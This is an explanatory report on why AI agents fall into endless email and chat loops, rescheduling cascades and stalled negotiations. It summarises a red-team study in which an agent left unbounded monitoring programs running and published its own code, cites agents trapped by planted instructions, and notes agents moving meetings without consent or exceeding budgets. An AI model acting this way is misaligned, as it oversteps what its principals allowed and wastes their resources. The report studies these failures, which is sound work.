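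Experience with AI agents in customer service suggests that the old headers are not enough. Ada, a company that sells such agents, found that its agents were answering out-of-office replies and other automatic mail. Algor and Belyea (2026) report in *Auto-reply detection* that some of these conversations ran to thousands of turns. Ada was already checking headers, but email programs don't all use the same ones, so some away notices got through.

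Ada's solution was to have the language model use the whole conversation to judge whether a message was automatic, and end the exchange if it was. The system now catches about 8,000 automatic messages a week, and Ada found no false positives when it tested the system on a set of its customers' conversations. But the engineers acknowledge that the check is not guaranteed to run on every message, as a separate check before the model would be, because the model carries it out as part of its reasoning.

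The Auto-Submitted rule can fail for personal assistants because an assistant may write from its owner's address without any mark, so its mail looks like the owner's. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude could send, answer and forward mail through a user's Gmail account without approval of each message, if the user enabled this. No maker of a personal assistant appears to have documented that its product sets Auto-Submitted on the mail it sends. Checking incoming mail is better documented. Cloudflare's *Email Handling* shows developers how to make an agent skip automatic replies, and Nylas' *detect auto replies* gives similar advice. Checking for the mark won't stop two assistants from answering each other if neither sets it.

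Setting the mark would create the opposite problem. An assistant that obeyed RFC 3834 strictly would ignore every marked message, so Ana's and Ben's assistants could never arrange dinner. Ada's system has a similar problem. It does not reply to messages it classes as automatic, and it includes messages from other AI agents in that class. Applied literally, this rule would turn away a customer whose personal assistant had written to ask for a refund. Assistants need a mark that identifies the sender as a program without causing the recipient to ignore the message. Two Google engineers, Chuang and Gustafsson, have proposed one for email in *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (2026).

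The seven-day rule is also a poor fit because it applies to repeated copies of the same notice, and a language model can thank someone a hundred times without repeating a sentence. Counting all replies to each sender, regardless of content, would stop the thanks, but a limit of one a week would also block the three messages needed to book a table. A looser limit would still work if only one side used it. If Ana's assistant could send Ben's at most ten unapproved replies a day, their exchange of thanks would end after about twenty messages even if Ben's assistant had no limit. But Ana's assistant might then have no replies left when Ben's wrote to say that the restaurant had closed.

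An assistant loses nothing by following the rule against answering mail with an empty return address, since a failure report never needs a reply. But it can't usefully send its own mail with an empty return address, because it often needs an answer, and another assistant would probably reply to the From line anyway.

Answering only mail that names the owner still protects against mailing lists, but not against a group thread with all six friends in the To line. Replying to one recipient helps more there, because it prevents the fivefold growth in messages. If the other five assistants write only to the person who made a suggestion, and that person's assistant answers each of them separately, each round stays at five messages. The exchange may still go on all night, and the friends lose the shared conversation that made the thread useful.

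RFC 3834 allows a program to invite replies from other programs if it prevents mail loops and sorcerer's apprentice mode. The RFC doesn't prescribe a method for preventing them. Its recommendations apply only to email, whereas Instinct, Muse and dots can also exchange messages with people by text or chat. An assistant that moves a conversation from email to text messages can no longer rely on Auto-Submitted, References or Received lines to stop a loop.

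## Why do conversations between AI agents fail to end?

The rules against email loops rely on programs withholding replies, which some AI agents can't do. Each time a message arrives, the software around the language model runs it on the instructions and the conversation so far, then posts or emails the text it returns. If the software does this for every message, the agent can't stop replying, because even "I'm going to stop replying now" is sent as a reply.

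The software can cause an endless exchange, and so can the model, by replying to messages that need no reply. A study from early 2026 gives examples of both.

### Four attempts to start a loop

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a scheduler. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and a memory it could edit, and most conversations were on Discord, a chat service. The setup was riskier than a typical commercial product because the agents had no restrictions on the tools they could use. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people use one agent.

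The looping tests grew out of a false alarm. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

The false alarm is a reason for caution when looking for runaway conversations on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where only AI agents may post. The site had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, but people may be behind much of what the agents write. Ash, for example, once posted a long account of its previous day there because its owner had asked it to. A busy thread is a loop only if the agents' own messages keep it going, which can't be determined from the number of registered agents.

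In the looping tests, someone other than the owner gave the instructions. The researchers first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

They next asked Ash to monitor a file that the monitoring itself would keep changing. Ash wrote two small programs and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition, so both kept running after Ash's turn ended. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

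In the third test, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own Discord posts, labeled with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation. The autoresponder on the RIPE mailing list had made a simpler version of the same mistake when it answered its own away notice.

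Finally, the researchers told both agents to respond to each other's posts and keep the discussion going. Shapira and colleagues reported in a February paper that the exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and ended when the owner intervened. Their website, which links to the conversation logs, instead says it lasted about one hour on February 8, after which the agents shut down their own scheduled relay jobs. The website's figure looks like a correction and is safer to use. The difference matters because nine days would suggest that agents like these cannot stop by themselves, whereas in the website's account they did.

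Within an hour, and without being asked, Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

### Instructions and timers

Ash's file check ended within minutes, while the relay ran for an hour on the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, because Ash's included a stopping condition, "until nothing has changed", and the relay's did not. The researchers report only one run of each task, so chance may also have played a part.

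A missing stopping condition also caused trouble in ordinary use. When the owners told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking past replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. That restriction prevents duplicate replies but would not stop a loop between two assistants, because each new thank-you from Ben's assistant is unread when it reaches Ana's.

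Timers can keep an exchange going even if neither agent would otherwise continue it. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes and tells it to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent returns a fixed phrase, which the software discards. But an agent that finds a quiet thread at each check may decide that the thread needs a follow-up.

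Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants each reply to a polite message with probability 0.9, so an exchange ends after ten messages on average. If a timer makes Ana's assistant check in every half hour and start a new exchange each time, the two send about 480 messages a day. The loop gain is still below 1, but the messages continue because the timer keeps starting new exchanges.

The agents in the study rarely set up such timers on their own and usually waited for detailed instructions from their owner. Before an OpenClaw update on February 10, two days after the relay, scheduled jobs also often failed to run. Commercial assistants that check mail all day presumably have more reliable timers, so the study may understate how much timers help keep conversations going.

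### Answering whatever arrives

Developers train chat models largely on conversations in which each message gets an answer and silence is rarely the right response. Anthropic tested an extreme case for the April 2026 system card, a report on model behavior, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. The user sent only the word "hi", over and over.

For about seven turns, the model commented on the user's repeated "hi". It then turned to some form of entertainment, often a serialized story, which it made more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story followed eleven animals in a land called "Hi-topia". The replies eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi", but the model kept replying and frequently invited the user to say "hi" again. A person would probably have become bored long before this, but another assistant might have accepted every invitation.

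An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reacted differently in an informal test. It warned that it would stop responding if the user kept going, and then replied "[No response]". A person would understand this as silence, but an assistant told to answer every message would reply to it.

### No way to hang up

Ash had the same difficulty in another part of *Agents of Chaos*. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, then deliberately dismissed each remedy as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove the researcher's name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its stored memory, and finally agreed to leave the server. This was an escalating loop driven by a human, in which the agent's commitments grew instead of a price.

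Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It could not mute the channel or halt its own processing, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a mute function. The matter ended when the owner told Ash it could stay.

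The best evidence that the option to leave makes a difference comes from Anthropic's earlier system card for its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". Conversations that ran to 30 turns usually became very strange. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns on average, usually after they had discussed consciousness, thanked each other warmly and reached a natural conclusion. The model was the same in both versions, so the option to leave must have caused the much earlier ending.

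Most studies of models talking to each other use a fixed number of turns, so the models can't end the conversation early. The results are informative about agents like Ash, but they can't show how often assistants that can stay silent would get stuck.

Agents also find it hard to say goodbye when they cannot leave the conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of Claude Mythos Preview. In 55% of them, the copies ended up discussing their inability to finish, coherently but in circles. In one case, a copy promised to let any further symbol from its counterpart be the last word. The counterpart thanked it and declared its own message the last word, but the first copy replied with a turtle emoji.

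People on the phone can also get stuck repeating goodbyes, but eventually one of them hangs up. Email and text messages have no equivalent of hanging up. Ana's assistant can write "no reply needed", but nothing requires Ben's to treat that as final, and it may well send a polite "Understood, thank you!" A closing signal works only if both assistants recognize it and neither replies to it.

### How repetition sustains itself

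A language model continues the text in its context in a plausible way. After twenty thank-yous, a plausible continuation is another thank-you, so a loop becomes more likely to continue the longer it has run. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) tested this by giving two models of similar capacity a seed sentence and letting each respond to the other's output, with no instructions and no shared memory. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept the repetition going. The experiment capped each output at 50 tokens, which often cut sentences off midway, so its results are weaker evidence about assistants that write complete messages.

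Models that reason before they answer can also get stuck. Shapira and colleagues list causes from earlier research, including a tendency to avoid the correct next step when it is hard. An assistant might similarly propose another date instead of asking Ana whether she could move her dentist appointment.

Habits can spread from one model to another during a conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns each. They represented the meaning of each message as a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the topic's average to leave mostly differences of style and behavior. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages drifted toward an end state typical of that model. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's end state, but not equally. Claude Haiku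 changed little and pulled its partners strongly toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was much easier to influence.

One statistic behind this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ko and Geiping score how distinct a model's end state is by dividing *d*², the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, by *W*, the spread of its own final messages. The scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But *d*² always equals *W* + *V* + *D*², where *V* is the other model's spread and *D* is the distance between the two models' average final messages. The score is therefore 1 + (*V* + *D*²)/*W*, which cannot fall below 1 even if the two models behave identically.

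Other results in the study are more convincing. Conversations with the same opening diverged over the turns, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Anthropic's data also support the finding about Claude Haiku. When two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 talked freely, half of their conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

This influence makes a loop harder to predict from one assistant's behavior alone. Ana's assistant might rarely reply to a courtesy when it writes to people, but start doing so after a dozen messages from an effusive counterpart. Ko and Geiping did not test this, because they fixed the length of each debate in advance.

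### How the tone rises

Tone can escalate to an extreme, as it did between the copies of Claude Opus 4 that could not leave their conversation. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic, which had not trained the model to produce this end state, called it "spiritual bliss".

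Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discussed the likely cause in a 2025 interview, *Claude Finds God*. Bowman favored the writer Scott Alexander's explanation, in which training gives the model a slight tendency to make a conversation warmer, and each copy builds on the warmth of the other's last message. Small increases would then compound, like the 5% raises in the bidding war over the concert ticket.

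Simple amplification doesn't explain everything, however. One of the interviewers pointed out that it should make conversations more and more manic, whereas these eventually calmed to near silence. Fish agreed that they passed through distinct phases, and did not know why this theme prevailed over others. The calm phase wouldn't help a pair of assistants, because a blank message or a single emoji can trigger a reply as easily as a paragraph.

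Models from different companies can also fall into this pattern. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* includes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They began by discussing the nature of consciousness and kept building on the same metaphors in increasingly ornate language. This is only one example, but the post describes the pattern as typical of models that talk to each other without particular instructions.

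Having a task seems to help, but not completely. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role in automated safety tests, about 13% of the interactions still reached the blissful state within 50 turns.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar case in a small but real shop that an AI agent named Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office. The staff gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to set targets and impose discipline. The two discussed business strategy in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes came in to find that they had been talking all night and had drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence".

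When the AI agents Cash and Claudius tried to end their conversation, the exchange became more extravagant, because each closing remark gave the other agent something even grander to confirm. In one excerpt, Cash celebrated an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with what it called the ultimate final response.

The manager, Cash, did a poor job of restraining the other agent, partly because both ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, because they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the late-night conversations, but Anthropic could rewrite both agents' instructions, while Ana can rewrite only her own assistant's.

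### Would better models simply stop?

There are good reasons to expect agents to get somewhat better at ending conversations. In 2025 Cemri and co-authors compiled MAST, a taxonomy of how systems of several AI agents fail. According to Shapira and colleagues, Cemri's team found circular exchanges and runaway token use across seven software frameworks for such systems. By February 2026, the agents Ash and Flux could end the confusion over the twin without help and, in the corrected account, the relay as well. Claude Opus 4 left its conversations early as soon as it was able to.

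One good model is also enough to end an exchange of courtesies. Suppose Ben's assistant answers every message, but Ana's newer one answers only half of the courtesies it receives. If Ana's assistant sends the first thank-you, the exchange lasts four messages on average. So these loops could become much rarer well before everyone has a better assistant.

Newer Claude models repeated different things from older ones, but most of their conversations with copies of themselves still degenerated. When Anthropic had copies of several models talk to each other for 30 turns, 32% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in spiritual bliss. That ending disappeared in the 4.5 generation and later models, but 57% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6, and 66% of those between copies of Sonnet 4.6, shrank to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview was more coherent and had the circular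 discussions about ending. Anthropic has since released later models, and repeating the 2025 experiment on them, with an option to leave, would be a fairer test of whether they stop when a conversation is finished.

A better model can also do little about causes outside the model.

| Cause | Where it lies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering every message | Model | The model's maker, and to some extent the principal through instructions |
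| Continuing a repetition | Model | The model's maker, or the assistant's maker by changing what goes into the context |
| Raising the tone | Model | The model's maker, and to some extent the principal through instructions |
| No option to stay silent | Software | The assistant's maker |
| Timers that reopen quiet threads | Software | The assistant's maker, or the principal if there is a setting for it |
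| No stopping condition | Instructions | Whoever wrote them |
| No shared closing signal | Between the two assistants | Both makers together |

More capable models might make some loops worse. A model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow "answer every message" more reliably, which raises its probability of replying toward 1. The two monitoring programs that Ash left behind did not need a model once they were running.

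Knowing when to leave is also harder when something is still unsettled, as in a stalled price negotiation. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users, and it mostly left those involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. It was least likely to leave ordinary, useful work such as coding or legal advice. If two assistants kept proposing different meeting days, their conversation would look much more like ordinary work than abuse, so a model with similar habits might stay in it for a long time.

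Some counterparts will prolong an exchange on purpose. Ash and Flux relayed messages to each other on a stranger's instructions, which used up their owner's resources. Shapira and colleagues also cite research by Zhang and co-authors, who planted instructions in text that agents read and trapped them in endless actions more than 80% of the time. Better models may recognize such tricks more often, but a fixed limit on replies would end the exchange even when they don't.

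## What can go wrong when many assistants arrange meetings at once?

An assistant arranging a meeting usually has access only to its own user's calendar. The host's assistant proposes a time, the invitees' assistants accept or refuse, and the host's assistant tries again until a time suits everyone. This works well while calendars have room. When they are full, an assistant may make space by moving one of its user's existing meetings, and the other people in that meeting then need a new time too.

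A chain of such moves is hard for the people affected to trace. In *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*, Modi and Veloso (2005) assumed, to protect privacy, that assistants discuss a meeting only with the people attending it. Someone whose Friday lunch is moved may therefore never learn that the chain began with a budget review they weren't part of.

### Two meetings that want the same slot

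Suppose Ana and her colleague Cara each want to meet Ben on Friday, when there are four slots.

| | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Busy | Free | Free | Busy |
| Ben | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Cara | Busy | Free | Busy | Busy |

Both meetings fit if Ben sees Cara at 10 and Ana at 11. But suppose Ana's meeting is already booked for 10. Ben's assistant accepts every proposal and asks anyone whose meeting is displaced to find another time. Ana's and Cara's assistants always propose their user's earliest free slot.

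Suppose Ana has a meeting with Ben at 10. Cara's assistant proposes the same time, and Ben's assistant accepts, displacing Ana's meeting. Ana's assistant then proposes her earliest free slot, which is 10, so Ben's accepts and displaces Cara's meeting. Cara has no other free slot, so her assistant proposes 10 again. At one change a minute, Ben's 10 o'clock slot switches between Ana and Cara 480 times in an eight-hour night, while his 11 o'clock slot stays free. This is livelock, with a loop gain of exactly 1, because each displaced meeting displaces one other.

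A fixed priority order ends the cycle. If Cara's meeting ranks above Ana's, Ben's assistant refuses when Ana's asks for 10 again, and Ana's moves on to 11. A meeting can only displace one that ranks below it, so every chain of displacements runs down the order and stops. A bad order can still exclude a meeting that would have fit. If Ana's meeting ranks higher, it keeps 10 and Cara's assistant has to give up, although both meetings would have fit with Ana's at 11.

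A temporary hold can also end the cycle, without any ranking. After booking Cara for 10, Ben's assistant could refuse all other requests for that slot for an hour, which gives Ana's assistant time to try 11. If the hold lasted only a few seconds, Ana's assistant might ask for 10 again after it expired, and the cycle would restart.

### Which rules keep cascades short

Modi and Veloso simulated an organization of 32 assistants, each with a calendar of 50 one-hour slots. The calendars of the eight highest-ranking people were 90% full, and those of the three ranks below them were 70%, 50% and 30% full. Each run added one four-person meeting. A run failed if the assistants could not place that meeting and every meeting it displaced within a time limit. Modi and Veloso tested each of four rules in 500 runs.

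| What an assistant does if the proposed slot is taken | Failed runs | Average rounds | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always displaces the existing meeting | 77% | 300 | 2,843 |
| Never displaces it | About half | 13 | 80 |
| Displaces it only if it has fewer attendees | 28% | 9.6 | 38 |
| Displaces it only if it is easier to reschedule | 2% | 10.4 | 49 |

Under the first rule, every failure came from running out of time, and more than 350 of the 500 runs displaced more than 16 meetings. These assistants held a slot only while they were negotiating a meeting. Once the host had confirmed a time, another meeting could take it.

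A rough calculation shows why full calendars are dangerous under this rule. Suppose a meeting has *n* attendees, the host proposes one of their own free slots at random, and each of the other calendars is a fraction *d* full. The meeting then displaces about (*n* − 1) × *d* other meetings, which is the loop gain. For two-person meetings, the gain is below 1 unless calendars are completely full. It exceeds 1 for three-person meetings once calendars are more than half full, and for four-person meetings once they are more than a third full.

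The third rule limits the damage because each displaced meeting is smaller than the one that displaced it. A four-person meeting can displace at most three three-person meetings, and each of those can displace at most two two-person meetings, for a total of nine. In practice there were often far fewer. But the limit rises steeply with meeting size, reaching 205 for a six-person meeting.

Under the fourth rule, a meeting may displace another that has a higher chance of finding a slot, based on how full each attendee's calendar is. If two people's calendars are 90% and 40% full, a random slot is free for both with probability 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. (The inequality printed in the paper is reversed, but this appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the paper's explanation.) In the example above, Cara's calendar is fuller, so her meeting would correctly take priority over Ana's. The third rule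 would leave Cara without a meeting, because both meetings have two attendees and neither could displace the other.

All the assistants in a run followed the same rule, but assistants from different makers might not. One that always gives way can keep a cycle going even if the others are more careful.

### Privacy and the number of rounds

The fourth rule works so well partly because assistants know something about each other's calendars. *Adaptive surrogate agents* (Sen and Durfee, 1994) had already analyzed how much assistants should disclose. A host's assistant can offer one time or several, and an invitee's can answer yes or no, or suggest alternatives. Disclosing more usually leads to agreement in fewer rounds.

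Suppose a host has two invitees who are each free half the time, so a proposed slot suits both with probability 1/4. Offering one slot at a time takes four rounds on average. Offering three at a time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, each round, so it takes about 1.7 rounds on average. This saves more than half the rounds, and the host reveals only about one more free slot on average, five instead of four.

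The host's assistant must then decide whether to hold all three slots while it waits. Holding them blocks other meetings, but a slot that isn't held may be gone by the time everyone accepts it. Sen and Durfee found that no combination of these strategies was best in all conditions. The best choice depended on factors such as the size of the organization and how many meetings it was scheduling. In *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, Crawford and Veloso built an agent that uses the most open strategy, sharing all its free times.

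*CalBench*, a recent benchmark by Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), simulated five people with 16 slots each and a stream of five three-person meetings. It compared language models with simple rule-based programs. When each invitee's program sent the host a full list of how inconvenient every slot would be, the programs scheduled every meeting, using about two messages per attendee. When invitees answered only yes or no to one slot at a time, the programs used about 7.5 messages and scheduled 62% of meetings.

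The yes-or-no program adapted Modi and Veloso's method, but its poor score is weak evidence of how well their best rule works. Zou and colleagues treated every person as equally hard to schedule and gave every meeting three attendees, so no meeting ever ranked high enough to displace another.

### Why acting at the same time is harder

When several assistants hold slots at once, they can block each other. Suppose Ana wants to meet Ben, Ben wants to meet Cara, and Cara wants to meet Ana, all at 10. Each host's assistant first holds 10 on its own calendar and then asks for the same slot on the invitee's. All three now wait for a slot that another assistant is holding, so they are deadlocked. If they had taken turns, Ana's assistant would have booked Ben before the others started. If the assistants refuse requests for held slots instead of waiting, and all try 11 next, they collide again.

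This is a version of the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Several diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for another. The forks correspond to the calendars in the meeting example.

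*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five copies of the same language model on this problem. Each copy knew only the state of its own two forks and could grab one, release what it held or wait. The copies could not send messages, and each condition was run 20 or 30 times.

| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
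| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Random moves did best in simultaneous play because they rarely coincided, whereas copies of one model tend to choose the same move at the same time. Two people with the same brand of assistant might have this problem more often than two people with different ones. The figures for simultaneous play somewhat overstate how stuck the models were, because a run counted as deadlocked as soon as nobody could eat, even if a diner could still have put a fork down. Claude failed for a different reason when its copies took turns. They spent about 36% of their moves waiting, and many runs reached the 30-step limit.

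Three changes each cut deadlock from 90% to zero in 20 runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often. The first told even-numbered diners to reach right first and odd-numbered diners to reach left first. In the second, diners waited a turn or two at random before grabbing. The third gave them three rounds of discussion before each move, but needed four to five times as many model calls. A single round of messages left deadlock at 87%, presumably because the diners could announce clashing plans but not revise them.

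The ordering rule also works for calendars. If assistants always hold calendars in alphabetical order of their owners' names, Cara's assistant must hold Ana's 10 o'clock slot before Cara's own. Ana's assistant already holds that slot, so Cara's assistant waits without holding anything, and Ben's assistant is free to book Cara. The other two meetings then need another hour, but no assistant is stuck.

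Models can still deadlock when they take turns. In a follow-up study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), newer models acted one at a time in a shuffled order. Groups of five deadlocked in 10% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% with GPT-5.4. The smaller Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but none of its diners ever ate, so a system that checks only for deadlock would have missed this failure.

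### Language models with calendars

Calendar tests are closer to what personal assistants do. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark, seven models discussed each meeting in natural language and then entered a time independently. They scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. Sending more messages did not reliably produce better schedules.

An earlier set of 504 games, in which all five assistants ran on the same model, did contain displacement cascades. In 74 cases, an assistant moved an existing meeting without agreeing a new time with the other attendees. Zou and colleagues counted 21 cases in which one such inconsistency spoiled more than one round of scheduling, and in one game a single displaced meeting made three rounds in a row fail. Nearly a fifth of all messages were short confirmations, much like the thank-yous in the dinner example. But each game had only five meetings and at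 most 15 turns per meeting, so a long cascade could not have developed.

Finding a time for a larger group is even harder. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents with private calendars could agree on a 20-minute slot when only two to five times were possible. Four fairly small or inexpensive models succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of cases when they talked freely, and in 42% to 63.5% when they also kept a record of rejected times and followed a fixed procedure for proposing and voting.

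The record alone helped most of these models considerably, but remembering earlier moves had not measurably helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with the forks. A likely reason is that a time someone has ruled out usually stays ruled out, while a fork in use a moment ago may now be free.

Models also tend to concede too easily. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found that leading models usually complete calendar tasks but frequently accept a poor time for their user. Such an assistant may also be quick to give up a slot already held by another meeting, the behavior that failed most often in Modi and Veloso's simulation.

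### Has this happened to real users?

Nobody appears to have documented a rescheduling cascade among personal assistants in real use. Instinct's founder has described assistants successfully agreeing on meeting times and group outings. A short cascade could easily go unnoticed, since it is not unusual for a meeting to move twice, but people would probably have complained about one that ran all night.

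A large cascade can happen only when many people have assistants, their calendars are full, and the assistants can move existing meetings without asking. Assistants are still rare outside particular workplaces and groups of friends. If one person in forty had an assistant, and those people were spread at random, all three invitees to a four-person meeting would have one about once in 64,000 meetings. A cascade is most likely in a company that gives every employee an assistant, because its staff share many meetings and the busiest people attend most of them.

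A small cycle can form with only three assistants, one of which always gives way, and one contested slot, as happened to Ana, Ben and Cara. If Ben's assistant had needed his approval to move a meeting he had already accepted, the cycle would have stopped at the first request he refused.

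## Do AI agents that bargain with each other get stuck, overpay or settle?

In experiments, two assistants haggling over a sale seldom go on forever, even though both have a reason to hold out, since every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. They usually agree within a few rounds. Most of the problems are in the terms they accept, such as a poor price or one beyond the principal's limit.

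### Why delay should lead to a quick deal

The standard theory of haggling is the alternating-offers model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Each refusal causes a delay that shrinks the gain to a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of its previous size. If both players are rational and know each other's position, they agree on the first offer.

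Suppose Ben would sell his bicycle for anything above $100 and Ana would pay up to $200. A sale creates a surplus of $100, the difference between their limits, and the price determines how they split it. Suppose also that each refusal destroys 10% of the remaining surplus, leaving a fraction δ = 0.9, and let *x* be the share that a proposer can keep. A player who refuses an offer proposes next and can keep *x* of the reduced surplus, which is δ*x* of the current one. The current proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, or *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

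At δ = 0.9, *x* is about 0.526. Ana's assistant moves first and offers $147.37, which gives Ana $52.63 of the surplus and Ben $47.37. If Ben's assistant refused, it could claim $52.63 in the next round, but the 10% loss would reduce that to $47.37, the same amount Ana's assistant offered. Ben's assistant gains nothing by refusing, so the bargaining ends after one offer.

In this model, a buyer pays more if she is impatient. If Ana needs a bicycle tomorrow, her δ might be 0.7 while Ben's stays at 0.9. Her share as first proposer is then (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 27%, and she pays about $173.

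### When waiting costs almost nothing

Another round of bargaining costs an assistant nearly nothing. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1's price as $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. At those rates, reading 3,000 tokens and writing a 200-token reply costs about three-quarters of a cent. If the surplus from a deal is $100, that cost is roughly equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9999 per round.

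The formula still predicts immediate agreement, now at almost exactly $150, but delay matters much less. Twenty refusals destroy 88% of the surplus at δ = 0.9 and only 0.2%, or 20 cents, at δ = 0.9999, so an assistant risks very little by holding out for another $10. If waiting doesn't shrink the surplus at all, the theory no longer predicts a single division, as Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

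Liang and Xu separate two kinds of patience that Rubinstein's model treats as one. Economic patience reflects how much the principal actually loses by waiting, while strategic patience is how patient the prompt tells the agent to be. The principal can set strategic patience at any level. In their experiments, the patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. Ana therefore has a reason to tell her assistant that there is no hurry, and Ben has the same reason. If both do so, neither assistant is under pressure to agree.

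In one set of 540 negotiations, Liang and Xu removed discounting, which makes later deals worth less, from the prompts. The agents bargained for longer, but the results followed the same general pattern. Removing the penalty for delay was not enough to produce endless haggling, at least in negotiations limited to ten rounds.

### When each side hides its limit

Rubinstein's players know each other's limits, but assistants normally don't. Suppose Ben's minimum could be either $100 or $180. His assistant would claim $180 in both cases, so the buyer can't learn his minimum from the claim. Delay can help reveal it if waiting loses the seller money. At a price of $190 and a δ of 0.9, one round of delay costs Ben $9 if his minimum is $100, but only $1 if it is $180. A seller who keeps refusing probably can't go much lower, so some delay is useful. When waiting is free, a seller loses nothing by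 bluffing, so a long refusal is no longer evidence of a high minimum.

Hidden limits can also conceal that no deal exists. If Ben's minimum is $220, no price suits both sides and the assistants should stop, but neither can be sure of that. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place unless an outsider subsidizes it, so even ideal bargainers will sometimes miss a deal that would have suited them both.

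### Early failures with budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargain with each other and with copies of themselves over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Buyers' agents were given the list price and a budget, while sellers' agents were given the list price and an estimated wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest level no acceptable deal existed. Another model, GPT-4o, extracted the latest price from each exchange and classified the buyer's response as accepting, rejecting or continuing.

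Some negotiations reached the 30-round limit without a decision. Zhu and colleagues call this deadlock, although livelock is the closer term because both agents kept talking. Typically, the seller had stated its minimum price and the buyer kept asking for a lower one. Weaker buyer models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. At the lowest budget, these buyers should have rejected the offer and left, but they often didn't.

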